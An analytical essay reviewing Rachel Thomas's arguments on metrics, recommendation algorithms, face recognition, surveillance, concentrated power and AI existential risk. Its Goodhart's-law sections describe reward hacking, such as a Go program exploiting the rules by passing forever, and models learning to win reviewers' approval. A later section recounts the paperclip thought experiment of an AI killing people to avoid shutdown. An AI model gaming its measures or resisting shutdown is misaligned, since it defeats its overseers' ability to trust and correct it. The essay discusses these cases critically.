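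Thomas tells Wysocki's story under her heading about the lack of ways to correct mistakes, but Wysocki did appeal, and lost. The official who designed the scheme said that a gap like Wysocki's between observations and test scores was "quite rare" and didn't necessarily mean anything had gone wrong. Appeals rarely changed a score. *Differential Responses to Teacher Evaluation Incentives* (Blazar, Adnot and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1.75% of teachers appealed in the first year, and 0.05% of all teachers had their score changed.

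The phrase "fired by an algorithm" also omits much about how IMPACT worked. IMPACT combined classroom observations, test results, the principal's view of a teacher's commitment and other measures into a weighted average between 100 and 400. Growth in students' test scores could count for up to half, but only for the minority of teachers in tested subjects and grades. The lowest-rated teachers lost their jobs immediately, the next group had a year to improve, and the highest-rated could earn up to $27,000 more a year.

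There is real evidence that the scheme worked. Dee and Wyckoff (2015), in *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance*, compared teachers who scored just below a cutoff with those just above it, who were probably very similar except that one group faced dismissal. The threat made low-rated teachers more likely to leave by 11 percentage points, an increase of more than half. Those who stayed improved by 0.27 standard deviations, and the prospect of a large pay rise improved top teachers by 0.24. The US government's What Works Clearinghouse (2014) had decided that a 2013 draft of the study did not meet its standards, because the draft did not give enough information to rule out other differences between the groups. Later work makes a fluke less likely. Researchers found similar effects in data from 2013 to 2017, after the city had given test scores less weight, the University of Virginia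 reported. An earlier study had also found gains in pupils' achievement, according to *Is Effective Teacher Evaluation Sustainable?*

Much of the improvement, though, is in the scheme's own ratings, which teachers had an incentive to raise. Blazar and colleagues cite a study in which Washington teachers improved most when they expected an observer, and mainly on easier things such as classroom routines. They also found that the effect varied widely between groups of teachers. White teachers in their first four years improved by 0.61 standard deviations under threat of dismissal. Black teachers at the same stage were the most likely to face dismissal and did not respond to either the threat or the money. Nationally, similar reforms had no effect on average, perhaps because most districts gave almost everyone a satisfactory rating.

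On this evidence, IMPACT helped the city's schools in some ways but may still have led to a good teacher being fired because other people cheated. That possible firing is enough to support Thomas's argument for a working appeal. To defend her broader claim that optimising metrics leads to bad outcomes, she would also have to account for the benefits to schools.

### Watch time on YouTube

In 2012 Google said that when people watch more YouTube, "it signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". Thomas objects that people also watch more when a video persuades them that other media are lying. Relying on Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, she writes that YouTube disproportionately recommended conspiracy theories about subjects such as climate change and mass shootings.

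Working from outside the company, Chaslot collected 84,695 videos in one week of April 2019 and counted how many channels led viewers to each. A video from the Russian state broadcaster RT, about the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 American election, was an extreme outlier. Thomas concludes that RT had somehow gamed the algorithm. That is possible, but the count doesn't show why YouTube recommended the video so widely, and the video drew only about 55,000 views.

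On 25 January 2019, four days before the essay, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that come close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those claiming the earth is flat. Thomas does not mention this. Chaslot, Marc Faddoul and Hany Farid tracked eight million recommendations over fifteen months and reported in 2020 that conspiracy videos had become about 40% less common among them.

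Later studies mostly find that recommendations have less influence than Thomas asserted. Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues tracked the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020 and published the results in *Science Advances* in 2023. A small group who already held strong racial and gender resentments accounted for most views of extremist channels, and they usually arrived through subscriptions or links from other sites. YouTube rarely recommended those channels to people who did not subscribe to them. In a study published in 2024, Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues built bots that copied real users' viewing histories, then had some of them follow only YouTube's suggestions. On average, those bots watched less partisan videos than the real users had chosen.

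Muhammad Haroon and colleagues got a more mixed result in 2023 with 100,000 automated accounts. At most 2.5% of recommendations came from channels the researchers classed as problematic, such as conspiracy channels, but 36% of the accounts were recommended at least one, and the share of such recommendations grew as right-leaning accounts watched more. In 2025, Naijia Liu and colleagues tested effects on opinion by showing nearly 9,000 people real YouTube videos on the researchers' own site, with either balanced or deliberately slanted recommendations. The slant had little effect on political attitudes.

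These studies can't show what YouTube did in 2018, because they describe the system after the change, which Chen's group names as a possible reason for its findings. Liu's experiments were also short, whereas Thomas was worried about months or years of viewing. But her essay presents the radicalising effect as established when it wasn't. Her narrower point, that hours watched are a poor guide to whether people are glad they watched, is better supported. YouTube seems to accept it, since it now also asks viewers to rate videos in surveys.

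### Goodhart's law and machine learning

Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, group these cases under Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975, after central banks had tried to control inflation by targeting quantities that used to move with it. The relationship usually broke down once a bank adopted the target.

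Their main argument is that machine learning makes a measure the target by definition. To train a neural network, engineers choose a cost function, a formula that turns the network's errors into a single number, and the computer adjusts the network to make that number smaller. This description is accurate, but it doesn't show that every such number becomes a poor measure of the goal. A program trained to win at Go, for example, has a target very close to what its designers want. The danger depends on how far the measure is from the goal and how strongly the system optimizes the measure.

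The paper gives four principles, each with cases.

- **Any metric is only a proxy.** Researchers who looked for predictors of stroke in medical records found accidental injuries and colonoscopies among the strongest. Their data recorded who had received a diagnosis, so the model had largely learned who goes to the doctor.
- **People will game metrics.** English hospitals with a four-hour target for emergency care reported meeting it for 90% of patients, while 69% of patients surveyed said they had been seen in time. Some hospitals kept people waiting in ambulances.
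- **Metrics favour the short term.** The American bank Wells Fargo pressed staff to sell each customer more products, as a sign of lasting relationships, and they opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts.
- **Companies collect many online metrics in addictive surroundings.** What people click on there is poor evidence of what they would want in a healthier setting.

Thomas and Uminsky also draw on AI alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four forms, all of which fit cases Thomas uses. In the regressional form, the proxy differs from the goal because a very high or low score is partly luck, as a teacher's can be. In the extremal form, a relationship that holds in the normal range breaks at the extremes, as the one between watch time and enjoyment might. In the causal form, the proxy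 is correlated with the goal but doesn't produce it. Good essays tend to use sophisticated words, but adding such words to gibberish only fools the grading software. The adversarial form covers deliberate gaming, such as altering pupils' answers.

Alignment researchers have also proposed a technical remedy, the quantilizer. It ranks a set of ordinary, presumably safe actions by score and picks at random from the top few per cent, which makes an extreme choice less likely than if it always took the highest-scoring action. The researchers note that results are worse by the chosen measure and that someone has to know what a safe set looks like.

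Alignment research usually looks for the fault inside the software. In reward hacking, an AI system scores well on its training or test measure in a way its designers did not intend. One program modelled on the Go-playing system AlphaGo learned to pass forever when the rules allowed it. Thomas and Uminsky study people and software together. This suits their cases better, since nobody could understand Wysocki's score without knowing what teachers at another school may have done. This approach also explains why their three remedies concern how organisations behave rather than how engineers train models.

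They advise organisations to use several metrics, combine them with qualitative accounts, and involve the people most affected. The law firm Clifford Chance, for example, stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including mentoring and quality of work. They also warn against reducing a set of metrics to one score, as IMPACT did with its observations and test results. Consultation, too, can be superficial. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarises a 2019 talk in which Thomas described how Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, consulted Indigenous people about a development. The company's 1,500-page report mentioned the consultation many times but adopted none of the 14 recommendations.

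### Would the remedies help with reward hacking?

Thomas and Uminsky count reward hacking as a subset of the problem they study and mention that the researcher Victoria Krakovna keeps a list of dozens of examples. They do not explain how their remedies would apply to reward hacking.

The three remedies would help here, though less than they help a school district. Using several metrics makes cheating harder only if developers keep some of them out of training. If developers combine them all into one reward, the model still has a single target, though a more complicated one. A metric kept out of training can serve as an outside check, but it becomes less useful once developers start training models to do well on it.

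In qualitative review, people read what an AI system did as well as its score, so they can notice if it passed a test by tampering with it. But if their verdicts feed back into training, the training also rewards the system for winning their approval. The paper cites a similar worry about software that explains itself, which may learn to give appealing answers instead of accurate ones.

The people a system affects can contribute most before training, when someone has to decide what counts as a finished job. If the system writes code, the programmers who will maintain that code know which shortcuts would cause trouble later. Affected people are less able to monitor the system once it is in use, because people often give it work they lack the time or skill to check.

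## Surveillance, concentrated power and the dispute over superintelligence

Face recognition led Thomas from writing about bias to writing about surveillance. In her 2019 essay, she presents it as biased software, alongside COMPAS and Amazon's recruiting tool. In a talk from late 2021, she cites the best-known figures, that IBM's product was right for 99.7% of light-skinned men and 65% of dark-skinned women, but argues that closing this gap would not make the technology acceptable.

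### When face recognition fails

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) obtained those figures in *Gender Shades* by running software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The software classified each face as male or female. Face recognition is a different task, in which software judges whether two images show the same person, so the IBM figures don't measure how often police software picks out the wrong suspect. They do show how an average can hide a failure. IBM's software was right for 88% of the faces overall, and *Gender Shades* warns that a company could use such a number to argue that its product was ready for sale.

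Thomas names Amazon among the companies in this research, but Amazon was included only in a follow-up study. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) found that Amazon's software misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women. The three companies in the first study had meanwhile cut their errors, apparently because of the bad publicity, though no regulator had fined them.

The test on members of Congress did involve face recognition. In *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, Snow (2018) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's default settings to compare every member's photograph with 25,000 arrest photos, and that the test cost $12.33. People of colour made up about 20% of Congress and nearly 40% of the 28 false matches. That is roughly one false match for every ten members of colour and one for every 25 white members.

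Amazon objected to the test's settings. Its software gives each pair of faces a confidence score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold, set to 80% by default. A spokesperson said 80% was fine for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals", but that the company guided police to use at least 95%, according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018). An Amazon manager then recommended 99%. Amazon reran the test on a larger set of photos and reported no false matches.

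This is a fair objection to the number 28. But a higher threshold also misses more true matches, so police with a poor photograph and no other leads have a reason to lower it. Thomas replied that Amazon had not been telling its police customers to change the default. If she is right, the ACLU's settings were a reasonable guess at what an officer would use.

Face recognition has improved a great deal since. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, modern systems make about one error in 1,000, depending on conditions, but they still do worse on some groups and are much less accurate on surveillance footage. By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States, mostly of Black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software matched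 him to a grainy picture of a hooded person. Nine is a small number compared with the 2,878 arrests that New York's police alone made with face recognition in five years, but it includes only the mistakes that were discovered.

The Federation also warns against relying on a person to confirm each match, because the software often compares faces better than people do and makes its mistakes on the hard cases. This complicates Thomas's first remedy, a human appeal. An appeal would have helped Gatlin if the reviewer had asked what other evidence the police had, but much less if the reviewer had only compared the two pictures again.

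### When it works

Some people responded to the research by proposing to train face recognition software on more pictures of dark-skinned women. Thomas accepts that the training data needs work but calls this response superficial. Police in several American cities have used face recognition to identify Black people protesting against police violence. She believes this is "unethical whether or not it works", and more accurate software would only make it easier for police to do.

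Events in 2026 have made the argument more pressing. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), an American federal agency, used two face recognition programs in Minneapolis. Three current and former officials said the agency was also using its surveillance technologies to track citizens who had protested against it, according to the Star Tribune's *How ICE already knows who Minneapolis protesters are*. A lawsuit described in Michigan Public's *Lawsuit challenges intimidation of DHS observers across the country* (2026) alleges that ICE officers in Maryland told someone observing them that they had used face recognition to identify that person. If so, the software worked, and the observer is objecting to being identified.

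OPB's *A new lawsuit alleges DHS illegally tracked and intimidated observers* (2026) reports that ICE's parent department denies keeping a database of "domestic terrorists" and says it investigates threats, assaults and obstruction, which are crimes. Thomas doesn't distinguish between using a video to find the person who threw a brick and using it to identify everyone in the crowd, and she condemns both. One of her examples falls between the two. In Baltimore in 2015, police scanned faces at a protest over the death of Freddie Gray, a young Black man who died in police custody, and arrested people who had outstanding warrants. Those people may well have been wanted for good reason, but police also searched the faces of everyone else in the crowd.

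Her evidence that surveillance changes behaviour comes from Hong Kong, where protesters in 2019 queued to buy paper train tickets with cash because they feared their travel cards would reveal where they had been. She asks whether fewer people would have protested without that option. It's a good question, but it can't be answered from the queues, which show only that people feared being tracked and that hundreds of thousands came anyway.

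### Privacy as a public good

Surveillance often begins without a public decision. Palantir, a data-mining company, let the New Orleans police use its software for six years to look for people likely to commit or suffer violence. Type Investigations (2018) reported that the deal never went through public procurement because Palantir supplied the software as philanthropy, and that key members of the city council did not know about it. Two weeks after that report, the mayor's office said it would not renew the arrangement (Type Investigations, *New Orleans ends its Palantir predictive policing program*, 2018).

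A writer for the ACLU, who had heard a presentation about the programme at a conference, pointed out that it was "actually not a secret". City officials had occasionally talked about it. The writer still concluded that cities need a regular process for putting such programmes before elected officials. Thomas wrote only that the council members did not know about the programme, which is accurate.

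Her August 2019 post on surveillance, also titled *8 Things You Need to Know about Surveillance*, gives a reason why such decisions should be public. She takes it from the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who compares data privacy to air quality and safe drinking water. Users of Strava, an exercise-tracking app, each agreed to share their running routes, and the combined routes revealed the locations of American military bases. No single user could have foreseen this when clicking "I accept". People can also lose privacy through choices they had no part in, as when a neighbour's doorbell camera films them.

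Thomas concludes that people need to act collectively, and she cites San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, which had banned police use of face recognition. Her case for letting the public decide is convincing, but a town can also vote for more cameras. By Thomas's own account, surveillance does the most harm to immigrants, the poor and people of colour, who may be outvoted and so would need individual rights as well as a vote.

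Thomas and Bartolo (2022), in *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual*, extend the point from privacy to algorithmic harm in general. They describe Bill Baine, who went months without unemployment benefits because the identity-checking service ID.me did not recognise his face. His screen showed a wait of 2 hours and 47 minutes that never changed. Besides the harm to Baine, they argue, there are societal harms, including everyone's lost hours on hold, deeper poverty and a loss of trust in public services. They compare these to pollution. Each release from a refinery may do little damage, but the total does a lot, and a person with asthma can rarely prove which chimney caused it. Following the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, they note that EU environmental law lets people show harm to society without proving an injury to a particular person.

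The comparison is useful for law but less so for measurement, because trust in public services, unlike sulphur in the air, has no agreed unit. In the ID.me case, for example, the number of people receiving benefits fell by 40% in the three weeks after the service came in, but nobody knows how many of those who dropped out were fraudsters and how many were like Baine. Thomas and Bartolo also admit that a government with the power to punish "societal harm" from disinformation may use it to silence its critics.

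### How automation concentrates power

Thomas published her 2021 talk in May 2023 under the title *The real risk of AI is how it concentrates power*. Arkansas and Robodebt illustrate most of the mechanisms: cheap decisions on a large scale, a lack of recourse, repeated errors and staff who can blame the computer. She adds feedback loops, since an organisation whose software produces its own evidence is hard to argue with. All of this favours the organisation over the individual, who has to spend days disputing a letter that cost almost nothing to send.

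Thomas borrows a test from the AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri, who advises people to ask how an application shifts power instead of whether it is fair. Software that identifies protesters with equal accuracy across demographic groups would pass many fairness tests but fail Kalluri's test.

Cheap software can also help people who have little power. In 2017 Thomas described fast.ai students who were using the same technique, neural networks, to help farmers in India prove how much land they owned so that they could get crop insurance. Her thesis therefore fits software that an institution buys and controls much better than it fits machine learning in general, and in the talk Thomas is careful to say only that machine learning "often" centralises power.

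The talk's title calls concentrated power *the* real risk, but in the talk Thomas never compares that risk with superintelligence or extinction. She had made that comparison six years earlier.

### The 2017 case for setting superintelligence aside

Thomas (2017) published *Thoughts on OpenAI, reinforcement learning, and killer robots* in July of that year to answer people who kept asking how fast.ai differed from OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. She says AI can mean either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she describes as a super-intelligent computer similar to a human brain, or practical software that does one job well. She argues that AGI is "a very long-term goal", while practical systems are already eliminating jobs, widening inequality and encoding bias. She therefore considers it a poor use of resources to put $1 billion into reinforcement learning, in which software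 learns by trial and error from rewards, without similar investments in those problems.

Thomas called AGI distant but gave no date, so her claim can't be checked against one. She comes closest to giving a reason when she describes reinforcement learning, the field many people thought most relevant to AGI, as teaching computers to beat Atari games. That roughly described the research in 2017, but it is weak evidence of how fast the field would move.

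Her post also makes the worry sound sillier than it is. She finds it hard to empathise with Elon Musk's fixation on "evil" superintelligent robots, but the usual argument doesn't involve evil. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, recounts a thought experiment popularised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligent system has the harmless-looking goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It might kill people to stop them switching it off, or to use their bodies as material, because either would let it make more paperclips. Thomas and Uminsky's 2020 warning about optimising one metric too far has much the same structure, so Thomas's own work gives some reason to take the worry seriously.

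Thomas's second premise has held up best, as the cases of Dobbs and Gatlin show. It isn't a reason to dismiss worries about superintelligence, since both dangers can be real. In making it, she also assumed that useful AI would stay narrow. In 2017, she noted, programmers trained and tuned a specific algorithm for each application. Now a single model can write software, prove theorems and draft a student's essay, so the practical AI she favoured and the general AI she doubted have largely become the same product.

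The third premise conflates two kinds of spending. OpenAI wanted to build AGI and to make it safe, and Thomas objected to the whole sum. Someone terrified of superintelligence could agree with her that it was bad to spend $1 billion on building it. Her post hardly addresses the separate question of whether to spend money on preventing a disaster.

### AI-written code and failed forecasts

Thomas still doubted AI companies' forecasts in January 2026. "Vibe coding" means using AI to produce large amounts of code, often without intending anyone to read it. *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (Thomas, 2026) compares it to modern slot machines, which play celebratory noises when a player bets 20 cents and gets 15 back. Developers see hundreds of new lines and feel productive, and may discover weeks later that the code is full of bugs.

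Her best evidence is a trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Developers using AI estimated that they were working 20% faster, but they were 19% slower. The trial is excellent evidence that people misjudge their own productivity, but its evidence about the tools was already becoming dated, because METR had tested those of early 2025.

The post also lists failed predictions, including one by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would be writing 90% of all code by late 2025. Thomas was right that the deadline had passed, but she calls such predictions "pure guesswork" without saying how much code AI was writing by then, so readers can't tell how far off Amodei was.

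Thomas's list contains only predictions that came too early, so it can't show how often experts predict advances too late. In 2017 she herself wrote that algorithms were more accurate than human radiologists at diagnosing cancer and that self-driving cars were safer. By 2026 her examples of hype included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would replace radiologists and Elon Musk's promises about autonomous vehicles. Beating a doctor at one task is much easier than replacing the doctor, and she may have drawn that lesson.

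Thomas writes that "we have automated coding, but not software engineering," arguing that AI does not organise large programs well. She still thinks AI coding agents are worth trying, and her own company uses AI every day. But she advises people to keep learning too, because anyone who stops will lack skills they need if the forecasts turn out to be wrong.

### Do the two worries compete?

In May 2023 a group of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, disagreed. Howard co-founded fast.ai with Thomas, but she did not write the piece, so its arguments cannot be assumed to be hers.

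They argue that executives among the signatories should shut down their data centres if they believe their systems might soon kill everyone. If the executives think the danger is further off and depends on some unforeseen scientific advance, they should put more urgent harms first. But an executive might put the risk at 5%, which is far too high to ignore but too low to make a shutdown look obviously right. Urgency also depends on how long a problem takes to solve, so anyone who expects safety research to take ten years has to start well before the danger is visible.

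Their point about power is stronger. They argue that a reckless or malicious person using AI is likely to do serious damage sooner than an AI acting alone. The executives warning about rogue AI were also proposing rules that would entrench their own companies, though the warnings could still be true.

Critics often add that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this and found that people who had read apocalyptic warnings stayed concerned about bias, misinformation and job losses. The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, which quotes Hoes as saying the study had 10,800 participants, concludes that such claims are usually false. According to the University of Zurich, Hoes concludes more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks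 does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The experiment is good evidence about public opinion, but a survey can't show how legislators and funders divide their limited time and money.

Kasirzadeh questions the division. She uses "decisive" for the usual picture, in which a superintelligent system causes one abrupt catastrophe. She contrasts this with an "accumulative" path, in which smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Her scenario, set in 2040, combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and the loss of rights, each of which makes the others worse. Governments watch people more closely, people resist, and governments respond with more surveillance, until democratic institutions fail.

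On this view, the harms Thomas writes about could belong to existential risk, although she has not argued that herself. In the pollution analogy she and Bartolo use, small harms also add up, but only to damage to society. The step from there to collapse is the hard part for Kasirzadeh, because many societies have recovered from dictatorship and economic ruin, and she leaves it to other work to find the critical thresholds. Her scenario shows how such a collapse could happen, without showing that it is likely. It still gives people who worry about extinction a reason to care about surveillance now.

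### August 2026

In her post announcing her return to AI, Thomas calls it "a genuinely useful technology" but also writes that executives' claims about it are so overhyped that they "verge on fraud". A decade after she set out to broaden the field, "a handful of billionaires" running the top laboratories hold more power than ever.

Her 2021 talk described a different concentration of power, from welfare claimants to welfare departments, which needed only a simple formula to gain it. Here power moves to the few companies that can afford to build the largest models, and it becomes more valuable as the models become more capable. If the executives are exaggerating less than she thinks, her worry about billionaires becomes more serious. It also comes close to a worry she brushed aside in 2017, when she quoted Musk's fear that a rival's AI could become an "immortal and superpowerful dictator",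 though she is worried about the people who own the AI rather than the AI itself.

She insists that the large companies "don't own AI". Models that anyone can download and run, such as Meta's Llama, lend this some support, though Meta is itself a large, established company.

Thomas's alternative is SolveIt, an Answer.AI tool designed to keep people in control of a fallible AI. They can edit its responses directly and decide what to do next. She also asks whether the big laboratories will let small companies keep building on their work, citing Anthropic's plan to charge more for access through its developer kit than through its web app.
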